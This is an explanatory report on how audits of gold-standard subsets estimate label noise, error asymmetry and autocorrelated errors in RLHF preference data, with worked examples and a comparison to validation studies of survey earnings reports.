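# Estimating label noise and autocorrelated errors in human preference data from gold-standard audit subsets

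## Preference labels, audits and the kinds of error

Each label in human preference data records which of two AI responses a person judged to be better. Developers of language models collect tens of thousands of these labels and train their models towards the kind of answer that people chose, a procedure usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people comparing responses sometimes overlook a bug in a piece of code, trust a fluent but false paragraph, or click through the last comparisons of a long shift without reading them. An audit estimates how often such mistakes happen, and in what pattern, by comparing a sample of the labels with more trusted answers and counting the mismatches. Survey researchers have long done the same, checking reported earnings against payroll records and reported smoking against blood tests.

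### From a comparison to a reward

A preference label records one such judgement, and an annotator is a person who produces labels. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA collected a public set of just over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 annotators. Each annotator read a conversation and two responses to its last message from different models, then rated the pair on a six-step scale from "much better" for the first response to "much better" for the second. A seventh option was for pairs in which neither response was valid. Three to five annotators judged each pair and wrote a sentence or two to justify their choice.

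To produce the published label for each pair, Wang and colleagues averaged the three judgements that agreed most, and they discarded pairs on which even those three differed by more than two steps. The remaining judgements agree closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.89 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level), and they attribute part of this agreement to the filtering. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports much lower figures for two other collections, 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2. The annotation tasks differ, so filtering may not explain the whole gap, but 0.89 is still a poor guide to how reliably one annotator judges one pair.

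Developers often simplify the record further before training. They reduce each comparison to a chosen and a rejected response and discard the strength of the preference, as *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) describes. These pairs train a reward model, a second model that assigns a score r to any response. The link between scores and choices is a formula that goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952:

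P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an option's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable by lowering the standard loss for each pair, −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) (*HPS*, 2025).

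Wrong labels affect a reward model more than their share of the data suggests. Suppose A is the better response and the reward model already scores it two points above B. The model then gives A an 88% chance of being preferred, so a correct label changes little. The slope of the loss, which sets the size of the correction, is 0.12. A reversed label pushes the scores the other way with a slope of 0.88, about seven times as hard. Developers then tune the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, so the tuning also optimises for any errors the reward model has learned. In the recipe that OpenAI set with InstructGPT, the reward model learned from 33,000 prompts and the tuning used another 31,000, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

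The harm from label errors depends on whether they systematically favour one kind of response. Random reversals pull every preference probability towards one half, but the better response stays preferred as long as fewer than half of the labels flip. Systematic errors can reverse the order. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which a fifth of all labels come from annotators under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a certain kind of response. For an evenly matched pair, the average preference moves from 0.50 to 0.53 and the fitted difference in reward from 0 to about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not shrink that shift. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet shown that strain affects preference annotators in this way, but the same arithmetic applies to any persistent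 bias.

### What an audit does

As a running example, suppose a developer has 50,000 comparisons with one label each. Annotators labeled them in 1,000 sessions of 50, where a session is one person's unbroken run of work. The developer can pay to have 1,000 of the labels, or 2%, rechecked.

The developer must first state the target, the quantity that the label should measure. It could be which response is factually correct, which one the user who asked would prefer, or which one an expert would choose under the written guidelines. A label is wrong only relative to a stated target, so an annotator who picks a warm but slightly inaccurate answer may be right about what the user would prefer and wrong about accuracy. For subjective tasks, Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, define the true label as whatever a specified adjudication, meaning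 a final decision by an expert or panel under stated rules, would produce for that item. This makes the target definite but, as they acknowledge, it takes a further assumption to say that the adjudication captures what anyone cares about.

The developer next samples the labels to check. These form the audit subset, and the developer should know each label's probability of being selected. The simplest design is a plain random draw. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) suggests having experts or a stronger language model re-annotate a random 5% of a preference dataset to estimate its noise rate, the share of labels that differ from the target. In the running example, that would mean 2,500 labels, more than the budget allows.

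Someone then has to obtain a reference for each sampled label, which is a more trusted answer to check the label against. For a coding question, the reference may be the result of running both programs. For a sum it is an answer key, and for a question about tone it is usually the verdict of an auditor, a person who re-judges the pair with more time or expertise.

Finally, the developer compares the labels with the references. The share of mismatches estimates the noise rate, and a cross-tabulation of labels against references shows the direction of the errors. If the developer knows who made each label and when, they can also check whether the mismatches cluster. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify the annotator, so part of that analysis is impossible for many existing datasets.

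An audit requires a reference, but some published noise figures that look like audit results were produced without one. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports 39% noise in HH-RLHF, an early public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, based on a detection method that flagged 125,334 of 321,600 comparisons as suspicious. How many of the flagged labels are wrong remains unknown until someone compares a sample with a reference.

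The comparison gives the true noise rate, apart from sampling error, if two assumptions hold. The term "gold standard" properly refers to a reference that satisfies the first assumption.

- The reference equals the target on every audited item.
- The audited labels represent the labels that nobody checked.

The developer can make the second assumption hold by choosing labels for the audit at random, with known probabilities, so that the audited labels represent the rest. Chew and Williams allow those probabilities to depend on anything already recorded. For example, an auditor might check most of the pairs on which two annotators disagreed and few of those on which they agreed. But the agreed pairs must still have some chance of selection, and the analysis must weight them more heavily to correct for the undersampling. An auditor who checked only disputed pairs and reported the raw share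 of mismatches would overstate the noise in the whole dataset.

No sampling scheme can guarantee that the first assumption holds. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) identifies the lack of a ground-truth label for each sample as a basic obstacle to monitoring preference annotators. Without such labels, the reference is another human judgement. It can be wrong, and its errors affect every estimate built on it. We assume for now that it is right.

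### Three sources of error

An audit that produced only a noise rate would leave the developer unsure what to fix. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from psychological testing that separates errors by origin. They write the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as the true value for the item plus an error, and split the error into three parts:

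error(i, j, t) = β(j) + ρ(i) + σ(i, j, t)

The terms add up on an underlying scale, and a further function converts their sum into the probability that a label is right or wrong. This matters for preferences because the label is a choice between two options and cannot be off by a small amount.

The term β(j) is the difficulty of the item, which affects everyone who labels it. For example, a programming question might have two answers, one with a program that works and one with a program that fails on empty input but comes with a much clearer explanation. Most annotators would prefer the second answer because few of them would think to test empty input.

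The term ρ(i) is a tendency of the annotator that persists across items. For example, an annotator may favour the longer response whatever the topic, a habit that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the common sources of error in preference data.

Situational error, σ(i, j, t), comes from temporary conditions at the time of labeling. For example, an annotator who normally checks the arithmetic in both responses may skip the check on the 48th comparison of a session and pick the answer with the wrong total, though she would have chosen correctly the next morning.

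The same habit can appear in different terms depending on how many annotators share it. If one annotator in ten favours length, the habit appears as an annotator tendency. If all of them do, no annotator stands out, and the habit appears as the "difficulty" of the pairs in which the worse response is longer. Retraining the annotators with the highest error rates would correct the habit in the first case but not in the second.

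Chew and colleagues estimated how much the odds of a label error vary between items, annotators and trials, using 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether one sentence in each pair follows from the other, and a label counted as an error when it differed from the consensus. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation was 0.74 between items, 0.30 between annotators and 0.22 between trials. An item one standard deviation harder than average therefore doubles the odds of an error, while an annotator one standard deviation worse than average raises them by about a third.

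The ordering is plausible, but the figures are uncertain. Four people is a very small sample for estimating how much people vary. The two "trials" were two ways of scoring the same label for error, so the 0.22 does not come from anyone labelling the same item on two different days. The consensus also came from the same four annotators, so an item on which they all made the same mistake would count as free of error. The balance changes completely if each annotator's own later verdict replaces the consensus as the truth, and anyone auditing preference data has to choose which of the two to use.

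### Four ways in which errors depend on one another

The model does not restrict how one situational error relates to the next, and Chew and colleagues list fatigue and learning among the factors they left out. But errors are rarely independent, and four patterns of error can look alike in a table of mismatches.

Errors within a session may be autocorrelated, meaning that a mistake on one comparison makes a mistake on the next more likely. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine people in an image-labelling dataset who had passed its attention checks but still lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. Because they selected these nine for their decline, the finding shows that drift occurs but not how common it is. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*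 (2026), runs of the same label grew longer over successive batches, from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. Runs of five or more became more frequent mainly for two of the three annotators, in the batches where agreement fell most steeply.

Fatigue is only one cause of autocorrelated errors. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), an annotator reported that several highly subjective texts in a row made the next text look more objective than it otherwise would have, an order effect that may occur without fatigue. When errors are autocorrelated, neighbouring labels carry overlapping information about the noise rate, so an audit of consecutive labels estimates that rate less precisely than its size suggests.

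Errors can also cluster by annotator even when they are unrelated in time. Suppose half of the annotators mislabel 10% of comparisons and the other half mislabel 30%, each at a constant rate and at random. Across the whole dataset 20% of labels are wrong, but an annotator's next label after a wrong one is wrong 25% of the time, because the wrong label probably came from one of the less accurate annotators. This can be mistaken for autocorrelation. Shuffling the order of labels within each annotator's work distinguishes the two patterns, since it removes any dependence on the previous label but preserves the differences between annotators.

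Clustering by annotator matters because a few people can change the results for the whole dataset. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, and the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. This gives an idea of how much influence a few annotators can have, though inconsistency is not the same as error. Labels can also cluster by larger groups, such as vendors. In HelpSteer3-Preference, one vendor's annotators mostly gave firm verdicts while another's hedged, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the vendors' training or perhaps to easier prompts.

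A shared error is a mistake that several annotators make on the same item, and a majority vote will confirm it. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a comparison in which an annotator picks a longer but incorrect response and a second judge, also biased towards length, approves the choice. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of labels are right, and that a checker approves 80% of right labels and 20% of wrong ones. Two independent approvals raise the probability that a label is right to 98.5%. If the second checker merely repeats the first, the probability is 94%. If checkers approve every label that favours the longer response, the probability for such a label stays at 80%, however many of them approve it. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that a method treating such approvals as independent can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

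The remaining dependence is between the label and the reference. An auditor who works from the same screen and guidelines as the annotator, and shares the taste for length, will reach the same wrong verdict. The two labels then match, so the estimated noise rate omits the error. A correct reference exposes errors that all annotators share, but errors that the reference also contains stay hidden whether the developer audits 1,000 labels or all 50,000.

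## Estimating error rates from an audited subset

Suppose the developer with 50,000 comparisons draws 1,000 of them at random and obtains a correct reference for each. The first response is better in 500 of these pairs and the second in the other 500. Annotators picked the wrong response in 80 pairs of the first kind and 120 of the second. From these counts, the developer can estimate how many labels are wrong across the dataset, whether the errors favor the first or second response, and how often the first response really was better.

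### The noise rate and the confusion matrix

The audit found 200 errors in 1,000 labels, so the estimated noise rate is 20%. Another random draw would have produced a slightly different count. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 1,000) = 0.0126

About 95% of draws give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate, so the margin is plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. That puts the number of wrong labels in the whole dataset between 8,800 and 11,200. The margin depends on the number of labels audited and hardly at all on the size of the dataset, so 1,000 checks would be about as informative for five million labels. This margin requires a random draw of individual labels, not of whole sessions.

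The noise rate treats all errors alike. A confusion matrix separates them by the true answer:

| | Labelled "first preferred" | Labelled "second preferred" |
|---|---|---|
| First response truly better (500) | 420 (84%) | 80 (16%) |
| Second response truly better (500) | 120 (24%) | 380 (76%) |

Two rates summarise the table: s, the probability that an annotator chooses the first response when it is better (here 0.84), and f, the probability that they choose it when it is worse (here 0.24). In medical testing, s is called sensitivity and 1 − f is called specificity. Each rate comes from only 500 pairs, so the margins of error are wider than for the noise rate, at about 3.2 percentage points for s and 3.7 for f.

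Annotators failed to choose the better response 16% of the time when it came first and 24% of the time when it came second. The 8-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Annotators seem to favor the response they read first. For example, they might pick the first response without comparing on 8% of pairs and make ordinary mistakes on 17.4% of the rest. This would reproduce the counts in the table, but other habits could too.

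Attributing the pattern to position is safe only if the developer randomised the order of the responses. If the older model's response always came first, the same table could reflect a preference for the older model's style.

If the order is randomised, the developer could detect the lean towards the first response without an audit. The first response should be better in about half of the pairs, so if 55% of all 50,000 labels favour it, something other than quality is influencing the choice. But the developer can't tell from that 55% how many labels are wrong, because annotators who ignored the content and picked the first response 55% of the time would produce the same share.

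### Recovering the true share from the observed one

Suppose that 55% of the 50,000 labels do say "first preferred". Call this observed share q, and let p be the unknown share of pairs in which the first response is truly better. Labels in favour of the first response come from two sources, correct choices in the pairs where it is better and mistakes in the pairs where it is worse:

q = p × s + (1 − p) × f

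Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.55 − 0.24) / (0.84 − 0.24) = 0.517

The first response was therefore better in about 52% of pairs, not 55%. The formula is more useful when "first" stands for a particular model, because p is then that model's true win rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI models that grade other models' answers.

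Lee and colleagues also show that the uncorrected share is too high when p is below f / (f + 1 − s) and too low when p is above it. In the running example, this crossover is 0.24 / 0.40, or 60%. There the two kinds of error cancel, so the raw share is right even though a fifth of the labels are wrong. The raw win rate can therefore be too high for a weak model and too low for a strong one, even when the same annotators judge both.

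The correction has a cost in precision. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the estimate, which in the notation here is:

Var(p) ≈ [ q(1 − q)/n + p² s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/m₀ ] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of labels used to compute q, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of audited pairs in which the first response is better and worse, respectively. For the running example, this gives a 95% margin of about 4.2 points. The term with n contributes only 3% of the variance and the audit contributes the rest, so collecting more unaudited labels would barely reduce the margin.

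The estimate is less reliable when labels are poor, because any error in q, s or f is divided by the denominator, s − f. This difference, which statisticians call Youden's J, measures how strongly the label depends on the truth. It is 1 for a perfect annotator and 0 for one who guesses.

Suppose the annotators were close to guessing, with s = 0.60 and f = 0.50. An observed share of 0.55 then gives p = 0.50. If the audit estimate of f were 0.52 instead, well within its margin of error, p would drop to 0.375. The same two-point change in the original example moves p only from 0.517 to 0.500. With 500 audited pairs of each kind, the margin of error on p for these annotators is about 31 points either way. If s equals f, the distribution of labels doesn't depend on the truth, and the formula divides by zero.

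### Estimating the truth given the label

The developer can also read the confusion matrix by column. Annotators labelled 540 of the audited pairs "first preferred", and the first response was truly better in 420 of them, or 77.8%. They labelled 460 pairs "second preferred", and the first response was truly better in 80 of those, or 17.4%. Applying these two probabilities to all 50,000 labels gives another estimate of p:

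0.55 × 0.778 + 0.45 × 0.174 = 0.506

A third method, prediction-powered inference, subtracts the average error. In the audit, 54% of labels favoured the first response, while it was better in 50% of pairs. Subtracting this 4-point error from the observed 55% gives 51%. The developer could also ignore the other 49,000 labels and report the 50% from the audit.

| Method | Estimate of p | 95% margin (points) |
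|---|---|---|
| Raw share of labels | 0.550 | 0.4, but biased |
| Audit alone | 0.500 | 3.1 |
| Inversion formula | 0.517 | 4.2 |
| Subtracting the average error | 0.510 | 2.8 |
| Truth given the label | 0.506 | 2.5 |

The inversion formula does worse here than an estimate from the audited subset alone, because it uses the audit only to estimate s and f. The truth-given-label method also uses the audit's direct evidence about how often the first response is better.

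This ordering holds beyond the example. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples and labels that are better than chance, subtracting the average error never gives a larger variance than the inversion. It also shows that the truth-given-label method reaches the lowest possible variance. For two-way choices, a tuned form of prediction-powered inference, which gives the unaudited labels less weight when they are less reliable, matches that variance. All of this assumes that the audited items are a random draw from the same data.

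### A comparison on Chatbot Arena votes

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models and pick the better one. Unlike in a preference audit, the human vote counts as the truth, and the noisy label is the verdict of an AI judge that reads the same two answers.

They compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash (493 human votes), Gemini 2.5 Pro (414) and Qwen3-235B (494), using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. For each pair of models, they drew 10% of the votes at random (41 to 49 votes) to learn how the judge errs, and used only the judge's verdicts for the rest. They repeated the draw 1,000 times and counted how often each method's 90% interval contained the win rate computed from all the human votes.

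Intervals based on the judge's raw win rate almost always contained the true win rate in one case where the judge's errors happened to cancel, but never did in several others. The inversion formula's intervals always contained it, but only because they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting the average error gave intervals 0.35 to 0.44 wide. The truth-given-label method and similar methods gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, which contained the true win rate about as often as they should.

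The inversion failed because the audit was small and the judges were weak, with s − f between 0.14 and 0.46, compared with 0.60 in the running example. The better methods avoided this failure but gained little from labels this poor. Counting only the 41 to 49 human votes would give a 90% interval about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than any of the corrections achieved.

The experiment is good evidence about the methods, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often human preference votes are wrong, because it counts every vote as correct.

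### Carrying error rates to another dataset

The truth-given-label method has a weakness that appears when the developer reuses an old audit. Suppose a second batch of comparisons always shows a newer model's response first, and that response is truly better in 80% of pairs. If the annotators behave exactly as before, 72% of their labels will favour the first response (0.80 × 0.84 + 0.20 × 0.24). The inversion formula recovers the right answer:

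(0.72 − 0.24) / (0.84 − 0.24) = 0.80

Applying the old truth-given-label probabilities gives 0.61, and subtracting the old average error gives 0.68. Both are badly wrong because how often a label is right depends on the mix of true answers. When the first response is usually better, labels favouring it are right 93% of the time instead of 78%, and labels favouring the second response are right 54% of the time instead of 83%. Even though no annotator has become more careful, the noise rate also falls from 20% to 17.6%.

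So s and f can transfer to a dataset with a different mix of true answers, but the noise rate and the probability of the truth given the label cannot. Lee and colleagues prefer the inversion formula for this reason, and show that, unlike the alternatives, it stays unbiased under such a shift. This doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who compare the methods on data with the same mix as the audit. A developer correcting the dataset that the audit came from should use the probability of the truth given the label. The inversion formula is the better choice for a new dataset with a different mix, provided s and f have stayed the same.

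That condition often fails. It requires annotators' errors to depend only on which response is better, not on how much better it is, which model wrote it or what the question was about. Some pairs in the second batch may have an obvious winner, and annotators will make fewer mistakes on those.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much judges' error rates change when only the model under evaluation differs. AI judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had an s − f of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09, barely better than guessing, for Gemma's. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.13 to 0.46, so chance is not a plausible explanation. On mathematics questions, the same judge's s − f was 0.52 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma, a difference that could be due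 to chance.

Sharing one set of error rates between the two models can be worse than making no correction. In the biology case, Fiedler found a comparison in which the shared correction confidently favoured the wrong model. In simulations with s − f at 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the corrected difference between the models was more biased than the raw difference. The inversion divides any mismatch in the error rates by s − f, so the mismatch causes more bias when the judge is weak.

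Fiedler advises estimating s − f separately for each model before sharing any estimates between models, which requires much of the labelling that sharing was meant to avoid. The judges here were AIs marking answers right or wrong, but the same algebra applies to human annotators. A developer who reuses s and f from last year's human annotators on this year's models is also assuming that those rates carry over to the new models.

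### What a single average hides

Error rates differ between models partly because some items are harder to judge than others, and annotators differ as well. Ahadi, Winograd and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels*, include both factors in a simple noise model. The probability of a wrong label falls with the annotator's general accuracy and rises with the item's uncertainty, measured by how unsure a trained classifier is about it. They don't specify a formula beyond these two directions. As they point out, even a very reliable annotator can produce a lot of noise on a sufficiently ambiguous item.

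These are assumptions rather than findings, though the small study by Chew, Eckman and colleagues described earlier also found that both items and annotators mattered. To see what they imply, suppose the 1,000 audited pairs divide as follows:

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful annotators | 15 errors in 300 (5%) | 50 in 200 (25%) | 65 in 500 (13%) |
| Hurried annotators | 45 errors in 300 (15%) | 90 in 200 (45%) | 135 in 500 (27%) |
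| All annotators | 60 errors in 600 (10%) | 140 in 400 (35%) | 200 in 1,000 (20%) |

The overall error rate is still 20%, but none of the four groups has that rate. Careful annotators' labels on easy pairs are right 95% of the time and do not need rechecking, while hurried annotators' labels on hard pairs are right 55% of the time, which is barely better than chance. A developer who treats every label as 80% reliable will trust the first group too little and the second too much. Correcting a reward model's training loss with one average error rate can cause the same mistake.

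The average error rate also changes when the mix of items changes. As models improve, the gap between two responses may shrink and more comparisons may become hard. If 80% of the next batch were hard pairs, the same annotators would get 30% of labels wrong, while the developer would still report 20%.

If the audit is random, 20% is still a sound estimate of the share of wrong labels in the dataset the audit sampled. The average s and f also give the right p for that dataset, up to sampling error, because the inversion uses only averages over the pairs in which each response is better. But it is a mistake to apply these averages to a single annotator, a type of question or a new batch. Chen and colleagues outline an extension in which the probability of the truth depends on the item's features as well as the label, but they leave item-dependent error to future work.

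Estimating separate rates requires many more audited labels. In the table, the 45% error rate for hurried annotators on hard pairs comes from 200 labels and has a margin of error of about 7 points. Rates for individuals are much less certain. If 100 annotators had produced the dataset, the audit would cover about ten labels from each. An annotator with two errors in ten would have an estimated error rate of 20%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 56%, which is too wide to justify dismissing anyone.

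### How little a small audit can establish

Many published audits check a few dozen items. The usual margin of error, based on the standard error, is inaccurate for samples this small, so statisticians often use an exact interval instead. Suppose an auditor finds 4 errors in 20 labels. The exact 95% interval runs from about 6% to 44%. Its lower end is the error rate at which an audit of 20 labels would find 4 or more errors only 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which it would find 4 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

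The same 20% rate found in larger audits gives much narrower intervals:

| Errors found | Labels audited | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 6% to 44% |
| 20 | 100 | 13% to 29% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 18% to 23% |

Twenty checks aren't enough to distinguish a 6% error rate, at which a developer might reasonably leave the labels alone, from a 44% error rate, at which the labels would be close to useless. The estimates of s and f in the confusion matrix are even less precise, because each depends on only part of the sample.

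In an appendix to *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a set of court cases labelled by outcome. Their main dataset contains preference judgements about creative work, and they keep the court cases out of their main results because a court's ruling is not a preference. To check the data, they read sixty cases by hand, twenty from each of three groups.

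In one audited group, 19 of the 20 labels were correct, and the group was called clean. Another group had about 20% noise, or roughly four errors in twenty. The errors came from confusing granted motions with denied ones, mistaking which side had filed a motion, and treating a stay, which only pauses a case, as its outcome. Chance could easily produce the difference between one error and four. The exact 95% confidence interval for one error in twenty extends to about 25%, so the group called clean could have the higher error rate.

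Spangher and colleagues nevertheless used the 20% to make a correction, inferring that an observed value of 0.70 for the noisy group implied a true value of about 0.83. They describe the noise as asymmetric, but the inversion formula gives the same result with a 20% error rate in both directions:

(0.70 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.83

An error rate of 6%, near the bottom of the interval, would give a corrected value of 0.73. A rate of 30% would give 1.00, and any higher rate would give an impossible value above the maximum of 1.00. The audit therefore supports the claim that noise lowered the observed value, but it barely narrows down the size of the correction.

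They later relabelled all 11,177 cases in one group and found 1,139 false positives and 164 reversed outcomes. If the new labels are right, 11.7% of the old ones were wrong. A sample of twenty from a group with that error rate would contain four or more errors about one time in five.

Reading a few cases closely can still reveal problems that nobody thought to count, even if the sample is too small to estimate how common they are. In the third group, a language model had invented 5 of the 20 summaries of the facts from court forms that contained no facts. Four of the five had the same label, so a model trained on these summaries could have learned to recognise the invented text instead of the merits of the case. Spangher and colleagues traced the problem to very short documents and consent forms and removed 2,639 of 52,841 rows, or 5%. If only 5% of summaries were invented, finding five in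 a sample of 20 would be unlikely, so either the sample was unlucky or the filter missed some.

It is also easy to read too much into a small audit that finds almost no errors. *ZooWork-ShopRanker* (2026) reports a check of 45 labels marking which of two products better fits a shopper's search. A panel of AI models produced the labels, and another AI model audited them and agreed with 43, or 95.6% (95% interval 85.2% to 98.8%). The paper rightly calls this a consistency check, not an estimate of accuracy.

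The 45 labels came in three tiers of 15, and both disagreements fell in the lowest tier, where only one family of models on the panel had produced a verdict. Errors would be expected there, but the exact interval for 2 in 15 runs from 2% to 40%. The two higher tiers had no disagreements, but if 22% of the labels in a tier were wrong, 15 checks would still find no errors in about one audit in forty.

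## What validated self-reports showed about error structure

A noise rate measures how often people err, but not whether the same people repeat their errors or whether errors depend on the true answer. Survey researchers could study both questions for earnings because employers record what each person earns each year. Their results contradicted the textbook assumption that errors are independent noise.

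### Earnings reports against payroll records

Each March, respondents to the Current Population Survey, a large US government household survey, report what they earned in the previous calendar year. In *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, Bound and Krueger (1989) matched the answers from 1977 and 1978 to the payroll records that employers had filed with the Social Security Administration. This gave each worker a reported and a recorded figure for both 1976 and 1977. The error was the difference between the logarithms of the two figures, so a difference of 0.05 means about 5%.

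The matching discarded most of the sample. Of 27,485 heads of household, Bound and Krueger could link 18,048 across the two surveys and find Social Security records for 9,137. They then kept private-sector employees whose jobs the records covered, and dropped anyone for whom the Census Bureau had filled in a missing answer. This left 2,924 men and 465 women. They acknowledge that this group probably reported more accurately than average, because people who gave inconsistent ages or education levels dropped out during matching.

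The records also capped earnings at the maximum subject to Social Security tax, $15,300 in 1976 and $16,500 in 1977. Nearly half of the men earned more than that, compared with about 5% of the women. Dropping these people would be harmless only if errors were unrelated to true earnings, which was one of the assumptions the study was designed to test.

Bound and Krueger fitted a bivariate Tobit model, which predicts true earnings in both years from both survey answers. The model treats a capped record for 1977 as "at least $16,500", and it is fitted by finding the parameters that make all the records, capped and uncapped, most probable. It assumes that earnings and answers follow a joint normal distribution, which isn't quite true because about 12% of men and 14% of women matched their record to the dollar, while a few people were very far off. Removing the exact matches and the outliers did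 not change the conclusions.

If errors are unrelated to true earnings, then true earnings account for 82% of the variance in men's reported 1977 earnings and 92% in women's, a share called the reliability ratio. Women answered for themselves far more often than men (91% against 32%), but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because reports from men who answered for themselves were barely more reliable than reports about other men.

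A person's errors in consecutive years were also correlated, at 0.40 for men and 0.10 for women. When Bound and Krueger looked at changes in earnings between the two years, the reliability ratios fell to 0.65 for men and 0.81 for women.

### Why changes are less reliable than levels

Suppose true earnings have variance V in each year, and errors have variance E and are unrelated to true earnings. The reliability ratio for one year is then V/(V + E). Let a be the correlation between true earnings in the two years, and b the correlation between the errors.

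Subtracting one year's answer from the next leaves a true change with variance V + V − 2aV, or 2V(1 − a). By the same steps, the change in the error has variance 2E(1 − b). The twos cancel, so the reliability of the change is:

V(1 − a) / [V(1 − a) + E(1 − b)]

Most people earn about the same from one year to the next, so subtraction removes most of the true variation. With V = 0.82, E = 0.18 and a = 0.8, the first term is 0.164. If the errors are independent (b = 0), subtraction removes none of the error variation, and reliability is 0.164 / (0.164 + 0.18), or about 0.48, so more than half of the variation in reported changes is noise. If b = 0.4, the error term falls to 0.108 and reliability rises to about 0.60.

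Suppose a man forgets $2,000 of overtime in both years. His reported change is right, but the average of his two answers is $2,000 too low. If he instead reports $2,000 too much one year and $2,000 too little the next, his average is right, but his reported change is off by $4,000.

The formula for a two-year average has plus signs where the formula for changes has minus signs:

V(1 + a) / [V(1 + a) + E(1 + b)]

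| Correlation of errors (b) | Reliability of the change | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

Persistent errors therefore make estimates of change more accurate and estimates of averages, such as a noise rate, less accurate.

In Bound and Krueger's data for men, true earnings had a correlation of 0.78 between years. Given the variances of true earnings and errors, reported changes in earnings would have had a reliability of 0.53 if the errors were independent between years. The errors' observed correlation of 0.40 raised it to 0.65. Women's errors hardly persisted, so little of the error cancelled when one year was subtracted from the other. But women's errors were smaller, and their true earnings changed more between years (the estimated variances imply a correlation of about 0.71), so their reported changes were still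 more reliable than men's.

A researcher with records for only one year could have estimated the 0.82 but not b, and so would not have known how reliable the changes were. Even with two years of records, a researcher can't tell why errors persist. Bound and Krueger point out that a correlation between the two years' errors could come from a fixed personal habit, such as always forgetting overtime, or from an error that carries over for a while and then fades. Clusters of errors in one annotator's labels could likewise have either kind of cause.

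### The same workers four years apart

A longer gap between surveys helps to separate these explanations, because a fixed habit should produce the same correlation after four years as after one. The PSID Validation Study interviewed 418 workers at one large manufacturing company in 1983 and 492 in 1987, including 275 who responded both times. It used a questionnaire similar to that of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US household survey, and compared the answers with the company's own detailed records.

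*Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys* (Bound, Brown and colleagues, 1989) compared the errors of 206 men across the two waves and found a correlation of only 0.073. Among men below the earnings cap in the Social Security data, the correlation after one year was 0.37. If errors fade by the same factor each year, that correlation would fall to about 0.02 after four years, whereas a fixed habit of misreporting would keep it at 0.37.

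With 206 men, the correlation has a margin of error of about 0.14, so 0.073 is compatible with the correlation having faded completely but not with 0.37. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because it involves different workers and different records. *Modeling Earnings Measurement Error* (Brownstone and Valletta, 1996) describes Jörn-Steffen Pischke's analysis of the same company's data, which supports a mixture of causes. In his model, the error combines under-reporting of temporary swings in income, a fixed personal tendency, and random noise.

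True changes in earnings over four years made up about 71% of the variance in reported changes, assuming that errors are unrelated to the truth. The errors barely cancelled over that interval, but true earnings had more time to change, and their correlation between the two waves was only 0.45.

The reliability ratio also depends on how much true earnings vary between people. On the same assumption, it was 0.85 for 1982 earnings and 0.70 for 1986 earnings at the same company. Bound and colleagues attribute the higher 1982 ratio to unemployment that year, which increased the variation in true earnings. The lower 1986 ratio therefore doesn't necessarily mean that workers had become worse at reporting.

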